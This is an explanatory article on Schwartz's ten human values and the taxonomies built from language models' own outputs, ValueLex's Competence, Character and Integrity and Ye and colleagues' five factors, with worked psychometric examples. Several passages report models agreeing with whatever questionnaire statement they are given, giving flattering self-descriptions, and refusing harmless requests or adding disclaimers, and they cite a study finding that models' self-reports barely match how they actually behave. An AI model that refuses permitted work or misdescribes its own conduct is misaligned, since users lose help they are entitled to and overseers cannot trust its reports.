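# Whether AI Systems Need Value Taxonomies Beyond Schwartz's Human Framework

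## Schwartz's theory of values and how a value taxonomy is built

A value taxonomy is an organised list of values, usually a few broad dimensions with narrower values beneath them. Psychologists use such lists to compare what matters to different people and societies. The best known comes from Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, who set out ten basic human values in 1992. Researchers have used his list to describe the values that appear in the answers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2024, several groups have argued that the list fits models badly and have built taxonomies from the models' own outputs.

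In *Beyond Human Norms*, Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024) illustrate their argument with a language model that is asked whether sanctity is important to it. It replies that sanctity isn't, because a model has no inherent sacredness, and offers accuracy, objectivity and respect instead. Sanctity belongs to a different human scheme, Moral Foundations Theory, but Biedma and colleagues also found that two of Schwartz's ten values, hedonism and tradition, have little relevance for models. The exchange raises the question of whether a scale that includes hedonism and tradition but not accuracy is the right one for a language model, though it can't settle that by itself, since developers have a large say in how an assistant describes itself.

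### Ten values and a circle

Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* defines a value as a desirable goal that applies across situations, varies in importance, and serves as a guiding principle in a person's life. Values are therefore broader than attitudes, such as opposition to a new motorway, which concern a single object. Care for nature is a value because it can affect a person's views on motorways, what they eat and how they vote. People also rank their values. Most approve of both success and kindness, but they differ in which they put first when they cannot have both.

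Schwartz derives the ten values from three requirements of human existence: the needs of the body, the need to coordinate with other people, and the need of groups to survive and look after their members. Conformity, for instance, is needed because people who never restrained an impulse could not deal smoothly with one another or hold a group together. Self-direction comes from an organism's need for mastery and from the need for autonomy in dealing with others. A language model has no body and belongs to no group that has to survive, so anyone who applies the list to a model needs another reason to think it fits. The obvious one is that models learn from human writing.

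The table lists the ten values and the four broad groups, or higher-order values, they belong to. The last column lists the 19 narrower values from a later version of the theory.

| Higher-order value | Basic value | Goal | Narrower values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Novelty, excitement, challenge | Stimulation |
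| Border of openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure | Hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, control of people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Border of self-enhancement and conservation | (added later) | Protecting one's public image | Face |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal |
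| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint, keeping to expectations | Rules; interpersonal |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for custom and religion | Tradition |
| Border of conservation and self-transcendence | (added later) | Accepting one's own insignificance | Humility |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Welfare of the people close to one | Caring; dependability |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; tolerance; nature |

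Psychologists had listed values before Schwartz, and Milton Rokeach's 1973 list had 36. Schwartz's innovation was to arrange the values on a circle, called the Schwartz circumplex. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022) explains that a person can pursue neighbouring values in the same action but typically cannot do so with values on opposite sides. Values become steadily less compatible the farther apart they are on the circle.

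Values conflict when acting on one has consequences that work against another. Someone pursuing personal success will often neglect people who need help, so achievement is opposite benevolence. Pursuing novelty undermines old customs, so stimulation is opposite tradition. Tradition and conformity both lead people to defer to outside expectations, so they are adjacent. Two axes summarize the pattern: openness to change versus conservation, and self-enhancement versus self-transcendence. Schwartz (2022) holds that people everywhere feel both tensions and describes specific conflicts, such as power versus universalism, as near-universal.

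The circular order of the values can also be used to predict how they relate to other things, such as attitudes. If an attitude correlates most positively with one value and most negatively with another, its correlations with the values between them should decline in order around the circle. Schwartz gives an example from the European Social Survey of 2002–3, in which more than 35,000 people rated how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Agreement correlated positively with hedonism and universalism, and negatively with conformity and tradition.

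Schwartz compares the circle to the colour circle, where each hue shades into the next and the dividing lines are a matter of convenience. In 1992 he called his own division "arbitrary", and researchers have since divided the circle into as few as two parts and as many as 19. So a taxonomy of language models' values does not contradict him merely by using different names, or three or five dimensions instead of four. Values that fit nowhere on the circle would contradict him, as would values that he treats as opposed but that rise and fall together in models.

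### The refined list and the questionnaires

Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues introduced the list of 19 values in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012). They searched the definitions of the ten values for goals that could be treated as separate values, and checked the candidates against maps of how questionnaire items clustered in 344 samples from 83 countries. Values that the longer list separates can predict attitudes differently. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for the security of society strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for one's own safety did not predict it.

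Schwartz's first instrument, the Schwartz Value Survey, asked people to rate 57 abstract values as guiding principles in their lives. Adolescents and people with less schooling found this hard, so he wrote the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which never mentions values. Each item describes what a person finds important, and respondents mark how similar that person is to themselves. For example, items about having a good time measure hedonism, and items about wanting a secure and stable country measure societal security (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2025, *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*). The current version, the PVQ-RR, has three items for each of the 19 values and six possible answers, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Shorter versions have 40 and 21 items. The 21-item form, which the European Social Survey uses,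 can separate only seven of the ten values.

The scoping review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* found that Schwartz's model of values was the most common in the cross-cultural literature it covered, with 34 articles against 10 for moral foundations. Schwartz reports support for the circular arrangement of values in samples from 67 nations. The largest test of the 19 values, by Schwartz and Cieciuch, covered 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups and 32 language versions. In the pooled data, all 19 values appeared in the expected order around the circle. When the groups were analysed separately, all 49 matched the overall map on its first dimension and 40 matched it on its second. The three humility items were acceptably consistent with one another in only four groups, and people in many groups did not clearly distinguish the self-enhancement values. *The Theory of Individual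 Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) later tested the questionnaire on 9,590 people in China and found that it measured the 19 values consistently.

To check whether Schwartz's list was missing any values, researchers in 18 countries added values of local significance that they thought he might have overlooked. These correlated as expected with values already on the list, and no new basic value emerged. Schwartz grants that no such check can prove a list complete. The builders of model-derived taxonomies have now begun a similar search for missing values in AI systems.

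### Starting from a theory or from a vocabulary

Schwartz first reasoned about what human life requires, then collected data. Another tradition starts from words. It relies on the lexical hypothesis that people develop words for the differences that matter within their group, so researchers can infer the group's traits or values from its vocabulary. Personality psychologists derived the "Big Five" traits this way, and others have applied the method to human values.

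*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure for building a value taxonomy. Researchers gather value words, mostly from dictionaries, and remove synonyms and obscure terms. They then ask people to rate themselves or one another on the remaining words, and use a statistical method to find the dimensions on which the ratings vary together.

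Ye and colleagues object that theory-first lists depend on the theorist's preconceptions and may leave values out. That is a fair complaint, but the lexical approach also requires judgement. Researchers must decide which words count as values, which near-synonyms to merge and how many dimensions to keep. A dimension also can't emerge if the list has no words for it.

Extending the lexical hypothesis from people to language models requires a further assumption. Biedma and colleagues take the hypothesis to hold for models because a model acquires its beliefs and preferences from training text, which already contains words for values. But the hypothesis concerns communities that coin words for what matters to their members, whereas language models learned their whole vocabulary, including "accuracy" and "fairness", from humans. A list of words from a model can show which human words it produces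 most readily when the subject is values. Statistics alone cannot determine whether those words identify dimensions peculiar to models.

### Factors, loadings and measures of fit

Suppose researchers score many subjects on four values and find the following correlations. The numbers are invented. A correlation of 1 means two scores rise and fall exactly together, 0 means no relation, and −1 means one rises exactly as the other falls.

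| | Accuracy | Objectivity | Logic | Adventure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | −0.45 |
| Objectivity | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | −0.40 |
| Logic | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | −0.35 |
| Adventure | −0.45 | −0.40 | −0.35 | 1 |

A single underlying dimension, called a factor, could account for the whole table. A value's loading is a number, usually between −1 and 1, that measures how strongly the value goes with the factor. Suppose the loadings are 0.9 for accuracy, 0.8 for objectivity, 0.7 for logic and −0.5 for adventure. The correlation between any two values is then the product of their loadings, so accuracy correlates with objectivity at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and with adventure at 0.9 × −0.5 = −0.45. Real data never fit this exactly, so the analyst looks for the few factors that come closest. Schwartz and colleagues treat 0.4 as the threshold for an adequate loading.

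Researchers name a factor by reading the words with high loadings, and "rationality" would suit this factor about as well as "caution". Factors also describe only differences between subjects. If every model scored equally high on accuracy, accuracy would not correlate with anything and would drop out of the analysis, however important it was.

Cronbach's alpha measures how well the items of one scale hang together. For a scale of k items,

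α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

As the BMJ's *Statistics notes* explain, the variance of a sum of independent items equals the sum of their variances, so unrelated items give an alpha of 0, while identical items give 1. Accuracy, objectivity and logic in the table above, put on a common scale, give 0.84. Ye and colleagues treat 0.7 as the standard minimum. Schwartz and Cieciuch require more than 0.7 for the four higher-order values but accept anything above 0.6 for the 19 narrow ones, which have only three items each. The lower threshold is reasonable because alpha rises as a scale gets longer, which also makes it easy for a long list of near-synonyms to reach a high alpha.

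CFI and RMSEA measure how well a model fits the data in confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies beforehand which values belong to which factor and then tests that structure. CFI, the comparative fit index, compares the misfit of the proposed structure with that of a baseline in which no variables are correlated. Its maximum is 1, and higher is better. RMSEA, the root mean square error of approximation, measures misfit after adjusting for the model's complexity, and lower is better. Schwartz and Cieciuch count a CFI of at least 0.90 and an RMSEA of at most 0.08 as reasonable fit. Schwartz and colleagues had earlier set the RMSEA limit at 0.06, and many statisticians now want a CFI nearer 0.95.

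Researchers often have to revise a model before it meets these thresholds. The first 19-value model of Schwartz and colleagues reached a CFI of only 0.869 in their main set of samples. After they dropped nine of the 57 items and moved another to a neighbouring value, the CFI rose to 0.915. Ye and colleagues likewise removed some values from their system to obtain clear loadings and reliable factors. This practice is normal, but good fit is more persuasive in data that were not used to make the revisions.

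Factor analysis is poorly suited to a circular structure because values on opposite sides tend to load on each other's factors. Schwartz and Cieciuch therefore fitted a separate factor model within each higher-order value. For the circle as a whole, they used multidimensional scaling, which plots values as points on a map so that the distances reflect the correlations. Pellert and colleagues stress that the map has opposite sides only if some values correlate negatively.

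### How a language model becomes a respondent

A base model has learned only to predict text, while an assistant model has also been trained to follow instructions and be helpful. Biedma and colleagues asked both kinds for their values. LLaMA, a base model from Meta, listed family, happiness, work, money, health and faith, among others. Tulu 2, a model with instruction training, gave confidentiality, competence, integrity, objectivity and respect. A related base model, told to complete a sentence that began with "I", continued with a question about upgrading computer memory. Biedma and colleagues chose these single samples as illustrations, but they suggest that the professional-sounding values come largely from assistant training. Ye and colleagues excluded base models because instruction-tuned models matter more for public use, so their taxonomy covers only the values of assistant models.

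The simplest way to elicit values is a self-report questionnaire such as the PVQ-RR, whose scores can be compared item by item with human scores. Biedma and colleagues avoided questionnaires because models' answers to fixed scales are noisy and prone to bias. Instead, they asked more than 30 models to list words for their values, using 15 differently phrased prompts. This lets a model name values outside Schwartz's categories, but it is still self-report. A model that has learned to call itself objective will list "objectivity" regardless of how it behaves in other contexts.

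Free-text measurement is meant to avoid this by scoring values from open-ended answers, usually with another language model as the scorer. After building their taxonomy, Biedma and colleagues compared models by having them finish 50 sentences, with openings such as "My greatest worry is". GPT-4 graded each completion for each value from 0 (conflict) to 6 (clear support). Its agreement with human graders was 0.8 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Ye and colleagues had one model extract value-laden statements from ordinary answers and a second model judge which values each statement supports or opposes. The second model's judgements matched those of psychologists about 90 per cent of the time on values absent from its training. These figures are good, but the scorer is still a language model that has learned its own standard for what counts as "rational" or "responsible", and any bias in that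 standard affects the score of every model it grades.

Factor analysis also needs far more subjects than there are language models. Biedma and colleagues ran each model at several settings for the randomness of its output and counted 525 respondents. Ye and colleagues gave each of 33 models 21 anchoring prompts, which are instructions to answer as an assistant that holds a particular value, to obtain 693 subjects. But one model given 21 instructions is not equivalent to 21 people. The researchers introduced some of the variation that the factors summarise, so the resulting dimensions may partly describe how models act out a role.

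Pellert and colleagues analysed the wording of the 57 PVQ-RR items rather than respondents' answers to them. They turned each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model uses to represent the meaning of a text, and subtracted what all the items had in common. The remaining similarities accounted for 55 per cent of the variance in the similarities between values in human data. A good part of Schwartz's structure can therefore be recovered from the language of the questionnaire. A model whose answers reproduce Schwartz's circle may only have learned what the words mean, so the match alone is not enough reason to favour the human scale.

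Biedma and colleagues conclude that language models need their own value system, and Ye and colleagues present theirs as better than Schwartz's for describing models and predicting how safe they are. On this view, a model-specific taxonomy should replace the human scale. The opposing view would keep the human scale because comparing people and models requires a scale they share. A third option is to use Schwartz's values to compare models with humans and a model-derived taxonomy to cover whatever that comparison leaves out.

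## The case for new dimensions from the words models choose: Competence, Character and Integrity

In 2024 Biedma and colleagues published what they believe was the first value taxonomy drawn from language models. Their method, ValueLex, collects the words that models use to describe their values and sorts them into three dimensions: Competence, Character and Integrity. They take the result as evidence that models have a value system distinct from the human one.

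### Why a human theory might not fit

Biedma and colleagues argue that a theory built on human needs may not fit a language model, which gets whatever beliefs and preferences it has from its training data. They also see a practical problem with questionnaires, because earlier researchers had found that models tend to agree with whatever statement they are given and that their scores on personality tests swing with the wording of the prompt. Their last argument concerns safety. Most tests look for one known risk at a time, such as gender bias, and so miss risks that nobody has thought of, some of which a good description of a model's values might reveal.

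Human values could still appear in models because people wrote the training data, and only evidence from the models can settle whether they do. A researcher could also avoid unreliable questionnaires but keep Schwartz's list by looking for his ten values in a model's ordinary answers.

### From 15 prompts to 197 words

ValueLex treats one model at one combination of sampling settings as one respondent. A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and then drawing one. Temperature controls how often it draws a less likely word, and top-p rules out the least likely ones. One respondent was GPT-3.5-turbo at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95, and another was Mistral-tiny at 0.5 and 0.7. Biedma and colleagues list only 32 models behind their 525 respondents. Seven are base models, two have instruction training only, and the other 23 are "aligned", meaning developers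 tuned them further towards what people want from an assistant.

Each respondent answered 15 prompts several times. Some prompts simply request words that describe the model's values, and one adds "if you were to have one". Biedma and colleagues address the respondent as an LLM or a language model in eight of the 15 prompts, and four more concern its responses or its "operational framework". This wording probably favours words about work, just as a nurse asked which values guide her as a nurse will think of confidentiality before pleasure.

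Matching rules and GPT-4 then picked out the value words from the answers. They found 43,884 words, of which only 197 were different. Three steps turned these into a taxonomy:

1. Exploratory factor analysis looked for words that tend to appear in the same answers. The eigenvalues, which measure how much of the variation each factor accounts for, determined the number of dimensions.
2. A clustering method called k-means grouped the words by meaning. It represents each word as an embedding and gathers the words around a fixed number of centres.
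3. GPT-4 named each group, which Biedma and colleagues preferred to choosing names themselves because they wanted to avoid subjective bias.

The clustering step would put "kindness" next to "empathy" even if no model had ever listed the two together. The taxonomy therefore mixes evidence about models with evidence about English, and Biedma and colleagues do not report how much each contributed. GPT-4 was one of the models under study, but it also helped extract the words, named the groups and later graded the models.

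### Three dimensions and six subdimensions

| Dimension | Subdimension | What it covers | Sample words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Self-Competent | The model's own abilities | Accuracy, improvement, completeness, knowledge |
| Competence | User-Oriented | Usefulness to the user | Helpful, factual, cooperativeness, informative |
| Character | Social | Social intelligence | Friendliness, empathetic |
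| Character | Idealistic | Lofty principles | Altruism, patriotism, environmentalism, freedom |
| Integrity | Professional | Professional conduct | Confidentiality, explainability, accessibility |
| Integrity | Ethical | Basic moral standards | Unbiased, justice |

The User-Oriented and Professional words are the best evidence for a new taxonomy. People demand "explainability" and "accessibility" from software and services, and Schwartz's list has no obvious place for either, although Biedma and colleagues see traces of his values in all three dimensions. Some of the categories don't seem clearly distinct, however. "Accuracy" is in Self-Competent and "factual" is in User-Oriented, but it is hard to see how a model could value one without the other.

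### What the base models listed

Biedma and colleagues also ran the procedure on base models alone. The 183 respondents gave 11,652 words, of which 564 were distinct. This is one distinct word in every 21, compared with one in every 223 in the main analysis. The base models' words included religion, family, marriage, leisure, money, power and nonconformity. The words fell into four dimensions, which Biedma and colleagues match to Schwartz's two opposing pairs of higher-order values: openness to change and conservation, and self-transcendence and self-enhancement.

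They infer that models absorb human values from their training text and that assistant training then narrows those values. They write that the values of assistant models "reflect explicit human expectations". This comparison is more convincing than the three dimensions, because the difference in vocabulary is plain without any factor analysis. But it also changes what it means for a model to have values of its own. If competence and integrity come from assistant training, the taxonomy largely describes the values developers asked for. It could still be useful for checking whether the models have those values.

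The base models' variety could also come from the prompt. A request to list one's values could easily appear in a self-help worksheet or on a company's website, and a base model would continue it accordingly. "Visionary", "leadership" and "empowerment", all on the base models' list, would suit either. Biedma and colleagues report no test of how well the four dimensions fit Schwartz's circle, and GPT-4, which names the groups in their procedure, was almost certainly trained on text about his theory. Four of the seven base models, two from Baichuan and two from the LLaMA 2 family, have chat versions in the study, so they could also have compared these models before and after assistant training, but they report pooled results instead.

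### The sentence-completion test

Biedma and colleagues adapted the Rotter Incomplete Sentences Blank, a psychological test from 1950, to see how strongly each model holds the new values. In this projective test, people complete vague sentence openings, and their answers are supposed to reveal their own concerns. The format also suits base models, which can finish a sentence even if they cannot follow an instruction. The original test has 40 openings, and the adapted version has 50, including "Other LLMs", "My data" and "Misinformation".

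On GPT-4's grading scale of 0 to 6, a grade of 3 was neutral. Biedma and colleagues rescaled the grades to run from 0 to 1 and took the average:

score for a value = sum of rescaled grades / (openings × sampling settings × repeats).

The agreement of 0.8 between GPT-4 and human graders is a quadratic weighted kappa. This measure corrects for chance agreement and weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

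Every group of models leaned towards Competence, and especially towards Self-Competent. Base models were neutral. Models with instruction training scored slightly higher on all six subdimensions, and aligned models scored higher still. Larger models put more weight on Competence and slightly less on the rest. Among model families, Mistral and Tulu emphasised Competence more than others did, Baichuan leaned towards Integrity, and GPT-4 scored low on Character. The LLaMA models varied widely on Competence and Integrity but scored consistently low on Character.

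The base models' neutral score is hard to interpret because a completion can be neutral only because it has nothing to do with values, as with LLaMA 2's question about computer memory. The finding on size also calls for caution, since Biedma and colleagues give no size for 11 of the 32 models, including GPT-4.

The openings favour the new taxonomy. Biedma and colleagues revised them to draw out all the dimensions found in the first stage, and several name a ValueLex value, such as "Being transparent" and "Feeling empathy". The openings may also explain why hedonism and tradition had so little relevance when the researchers scored GPT-4, Mistral-Large and LLaMA 2 70B Chat on Schwartz's values. Few of the openings touch on pleasure or custom, so the models had little occasion to mention either.

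### Whether the dimensions conflict

Biedma and colleagues hold that their dimensions do not conflict, unlike opposite values on Schwartz's circle, and that a model does not have to choose between Competence and Character. They suggest this is because models have no personal motives or social life.

Lists of words are poor evidence about whether a model's values conflict. A model can write both "accuracy" and "kindness" without choosing between them, whereas Schwartz's conflicts appear when someone can't have both. The sentence-completion results do hint at a conflict, because larger models scored higher on Competence and slightly lower elsewhere, which Biedma and colleagues call a trade-off. Ye and colleagues, using a different method, found opposed dimensions in assistant models.

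Models can reproduce the conflicts between Schwartz's own values. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) gave the PVQ-RR to six models, 300 times for each of five kinds of prompt. In one kind, they told the model to answer as a person who holds a particular value, such as obeying all rules and laws. The models then rated that value highest, its neighbours on the circle a little lower, and the values on the far side lowest. With plain instructions, the answers barely varied and their structure looked much less human. So a model can play a person whose values conflict, but this does not tell us whether Competence and Character conflict in an assistant without an assigned persona.

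Other researchers have looked inside models for a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to each value. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) gives some support to Biedma and colleagues. Values from the same higher-order group had similar directions, but so did some pairs that Schwartz treats as opposed, such as security and self-direction. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) gives evidence against them. One set of directions for the ten values formed clusters that matched Schwartz's higher-order groups, although a second set did not recover his circle. Both results concern how a model represents values rather than which one it would give up if it had to choose, and two values can have similar representations because their descriptions use similar words.

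### Flattering answers and missing values

Ye and colleagues made the most detailed criticism of ValueLex when they presented their own taxonomy in 2025. They object first to asking models directly what they value. People tend to report the values that others approve of, and may not recognise some of their own until a situation brings them out. Ye and colleagues expect models to give similarly generic and favourable answers to direct questions.

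In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about things that language models in particular do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The models described themselves consistently, but their descriptions barely correlated with how people rated their actual answers (0.09 on average). The items covered habits of behaviour instead of values, and used rating scales instead of word lists. Even so, a vocabulary made for models doesn't make their self-reports a reliable guide to their behaviour.

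One result in that study bears on ValueLex. On responsiveness, a broad factor for being a good assistant, models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but only at 0.18 with ratings by humans. Contreras treats the gap as suggestive because it rests on 25 models. If the gap is real, GPT-4 could accept another model's stated values when a person would not.

The second objection is that the word list has gaps. Ye and colleagues used embeddings to compare the ValueLex words with Schwartz's ten values and found none close enough to achievement, self-direction or hedonism. They then asked models for advice on everyday dilemmas and found all three values in the answers. One answer encouraged the user to take a challenging course for the sake of their career, and another said that art should bring joy instead of financial stress.

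This objection is weaker than the first. Many readers would count "freedom", a ValueLex word, and "independence", which is on the base models' list, towards self-direction, so whether a value is missing depends on how strict the cut-off is. It is also unclear whose values the advice expresses. When a model tells a user to consider how much they would enjoy living in a new city, the advice may only reflect the fact that people like to enjoy themselves.

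### Why co-occurrence is not correlation

The third objection concerns the factor analysis. When people rate every value, those who rate fairness highly usually rate justice highly too, so the two correlate. ValueLex has no ratings and relies on which words appear together. Ye and colleagues argue that this co-occurrence differs from correlation between ratings, and a simple example shows why.

Suppose models produce 100 lists of values. "Fairness" appears in 50 of them and "justice" in 50. If the two words were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25 lists. But a model that has already written "fairness" may feel no need for a near-synonym, so suppose they appear together in only 5. The correlation between two words that appear in a and b of n lists, and together in c, is

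r = (n × c − a × b) / √(a(n − a) × b(n − b)).

The result here is (500 − 2,500) / 2,500 = −0.8, so two words that mean almost the same thing look like opposites. The table adds two more invented pairs.

| Pair | Lists with each word | Together by chance | Together in fact | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness, justice | 50 and 50 | 25 | 5 | −0.80 |
| Accuracy, respect | 90 and 90 | 81 | 81 | 0 |
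| Adventure, novelty | 5 and 5 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.79 |

The number of lists in which two words appear together is a misleading measure of how closely they are linked. Accuracy and respect appear together in 81 lists only because both are common, while adventure and novelty are closely linked but appear together in just four. The correlation corrects for how common the words are, but it still makes synonyms look opposed.

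The clustering step can repair some of this damage. In the final taxonomy, fairness and justice both belong to Integrity, but that grouping comes from the meanings of the words rather than from the lists.

Ye and colleagues also assigned each ValueLex word to the nearest of Schwartz's ten values, counted how often the values appeared together, and rescaled the counts. Hedonism and stimulation, which are neighbours on the circle, scored −0.73, the lowest of all 45 pairs. Benevolence and achievement, which Schwartz treats as opposed, scored 0.71. Ye and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence does not reveal how values are related.

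The test is less decisive than the arithmetic because it treats Schwartz's circle as correct, when the dispute is about whether models follow it. It also includes the three values that no ValueLex word matched under the previous objection's stricter standard. Still, hedonism and stimulation scored below zero with every other value, while achievement scored above zero with seven of the other nine. We would expect this if the counts mostly reflected how common each value's words were.

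### How many respondents there really were

Finally, Ye and colleagues doubt that changing the temperature creates a new respondent, because it does not steer a model towards different values. They cite Rozen and colleagues, who found little variation under plain instructions at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) similarly reports that when models rated how true various statements were, their ratings were practically identical from one run to the next, even at a high temperature. Lists of words may vary more than ratings do, but a second list from GPT-4 still does not add a new respondent.

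Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, calls the mistake pseudoreplication: researchers count repeated observations of one subject as if they came from several. A standard formula for clustered samples shows how much it can matter. If N respondents come in groups of m, and members of a group correlate at ρ, they carry about as much information as

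N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent respondents. ValueLex has 525 respondents from at most 32 models, or about 16 for each model. If runs of the same model correlated at 0.9, the 525 would be worth about 35. The true figure for ValueLex is unknown, but 35 subjects would be very few for sorting 197 words into dimensions.

Even the models aren't fully independent of one another. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), which counts repeated runs of a model as one subject, points out that models share training text, go through similar assistant training, and are sometimes trained on another model's outputs (distillation).

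Factor analysis is possible with a small number of models, but replication is then essential. Contreras weighted the repeated runs so that each of the 25 models counted once, and found that the factors reappeared in separate halves of the data. They also remained largely stable when Contreras removed each of the 17 developers in turn, although one factor became unstable without OpenAI's models. Biedma and colleagues report no such checks for Competence, Character and Integrity.

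## The case for new dimensions from models' free-text answers: a five-factor system

Ye and colleagues at Peking University built their taxonomy from the advice models give, rather than the words models use to describe themselves. They put everyday dilemmas to 33 models, scored the answers for 123 values, and found five factors: Social Responsibility, Risk-Taking, Rule-Following, Self-Competence and Rationality. Their method, the Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach, follows the usual lexical procedure but replaces the dictionaries, questionnaires and human raters with language models.

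### Why score advice instead of asking

The scoring method comes from *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by an overlapping team. The paper compared the method with questionnaires on 17 models, and some of the questionnaire results were useless. On an inventory of 14 life values, three models gave every value the top score, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave all 14 the same middling score. Vicuna 7B gave no usable answers to three of the four questionnaires.

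A model that agrees with every questionnaire item scores higher on every value than one that gives neutral answers, and such differences make all the values seem to rise and fall together. In the questionnaire data, almost all of Schwartz's ten values correlated positively, even those he treats as opposed. Subtracting each model's average score, the usual remedy with human respondents, did not restore the pattern his theory predicts. Scores from free-text answers came closer to it, with positive correlations between neighbouring values and negative ones between distant values. Free-text scores were also more consistent across theories. For example, Schwartz's hedonism and another theory's indulgence correlated at 0.65 in free text and 0.30 in questionnaires.

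Ye and colleagues add that open-ended answers are closer to what users see, and that researchers can collect them for any setting they care about. *Large Language Model Psychometrics*, a 2025 review by some of the same researchers, finds that values from questionnaires often differ from those in open-ended answers. It reports that models answering Schwartz's questionnaires tend to favour conformity and oppose achievement. In the free-text scores from 2024, however, all 17 models opposed conformity and strongly supported achievement.

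This disagreement shows that the choice of method matters, but not that the free-text method is the right one. People who ask for advice usually want to achieve something, so helpful advice will tend to support achievement whatever the model would otherwise favour.

### From 127,407 mentions to 123 values

Ye and colleagues first needed a vocabulary. They took model-written text from four sources:

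- *ValueBench* (2024), a benchmark that turns items from human questionnaires into requests for advice. "I believe everyone deserves equal rights", for example, becomes a question about whether the user should believe it.
- The answers collected for the 2024 paper.
- The words that models listed for ValueLex.
- BeaverTails, a collection of model answers for safety research, from which they used 3,012 responses.

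A language model split longer answers into "perceptions", short statements that each express one value-laden point. A second model, Kaleido, then named the values behind each statement. In Ye and colleagues' illustration, the writer of a diary entry hands some found money to a police officer and hopes to do well in the next exam. The entry yields one statement about generosity, which Kaleido labels "honesty" and "altruism", and another about the exam, which it labels "personal growth", "self-improvement" and "achievement". In an earlier test of Kaleido, three human annotators all approved 91 per cent of the values it produced.

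| Source | Different values | Mentions of values | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ValueBench* | 330 | 37,526 | 11,928 |
| Ye and colleagues, 2024 | 361 | 62,762 | 24,179 |
| ValueLex | 745 | 5,151 | – |
| BeaverTails | 395 | 21,968 | 10,008 |
| All four together | 1,183 | 127,407 | – |

Ye and colleagues criticise ValueLex for asking models directly, but its lists contain 63 per cent of the different values in the pool. Those lists account for only 4 per cent of the mentions, however, and Ye and colleagues next dropped the less frequent name whenever two overlapped heavily in wording or meaning. For example, they kept "well-being", with 14,701 mentions, and dropped "health", with 826. This step reduced 1,183 names to 123.

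How often a value comes up depends partly on what people ask. Questions about careers will produce many mentions of autonomy, and a set of questions about illness would probably have kept "health" on the list. The list therefore reflects the questions in the four sources as well as the models that answered them.

To check its coverage, Ye and colleagues took 512 real conversations between people and chatbots, from four types of conversation likely to involve values. Every conversation touched on at least six of the 123 values, and the average was 47.6. Schwartz's ten values covered 93 per cent of the conversations. We should expect 123 narrow values to catch more than ten broad ones, but the average is more worrying, because few conversations can concern 48 separate values. Either many of the 123 still overlap or the model that detects them finds too many.

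### From an answer to a score

Ye and colleagues then had a language model write one question for each of the 123 values. They told it to pose as a user who wants advice and to prefer dilemmas, such as whether to help others when doing so requires great personal sacrifice. Every subject answered all 123 questions.

Suppose a user asks whether to take a creative job or a highly structured one, and the model recommends the creative job. The parser reduces the answer to the statement "Preference for a creative job over a highly structured one", an example from Ye and colleagues' own diagram. The scoring model, ValueLlama, then estimates two things for each value: the probability that the statement is relevant to it, and the probabilities that the statement supports it, opposes it or could go either way. If relevance is above 0.5 and the likeliest verdict is support or opposition, then

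score = probability of support − probability of opposition.

Otherwise the statement does not count for that value. The probabilities below are invented.

| Value | Relevant | Supports | Opposes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| Order | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.78 | −0.72 |
| Achievement | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.15 | none (could go either way) |
| Punctuality | 0.08 | – | – | none (not relevant) |

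A subject's score for a value is the average over all the statements that count. If two other statements from this subject scored 0.60 and 0.90 on order, its score for order would be (−0.72 + 0.60 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.26.

The average ignores how often a value comes up. A value a model mentions twice, favourably both times, scores higher than one it mentions constantly with a few reservations. This probably explains an odd result in the 2024 paper, where GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.00 on spirituality, 0.96 on responsibility and 0.85 on concern for others. All 17 models scored at least 0.85 on spirituality. Schwartz's theory is about which values matter more than others, but these scores mostly show whether a model describes a value favourably when it comes up.

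### How well the scorer works

ValueLlama is a version of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. Ye and colleagues trained it on two thousand items from 44 questionnaires written for people, and on a larger set of everyday situations. A language model had labelled the situations with values, and human annotators had checked the labels. The figure of about 90 per cent agreement with psychologists comes from a test on 200 questionnaire items, covering 50 values, that Ye and colleagues held out of training. ValueLlama judged relevance correctly in 90.0 per cent of cases and direction in 91.5 per cent, compared with 79.8 and 87.5 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo.

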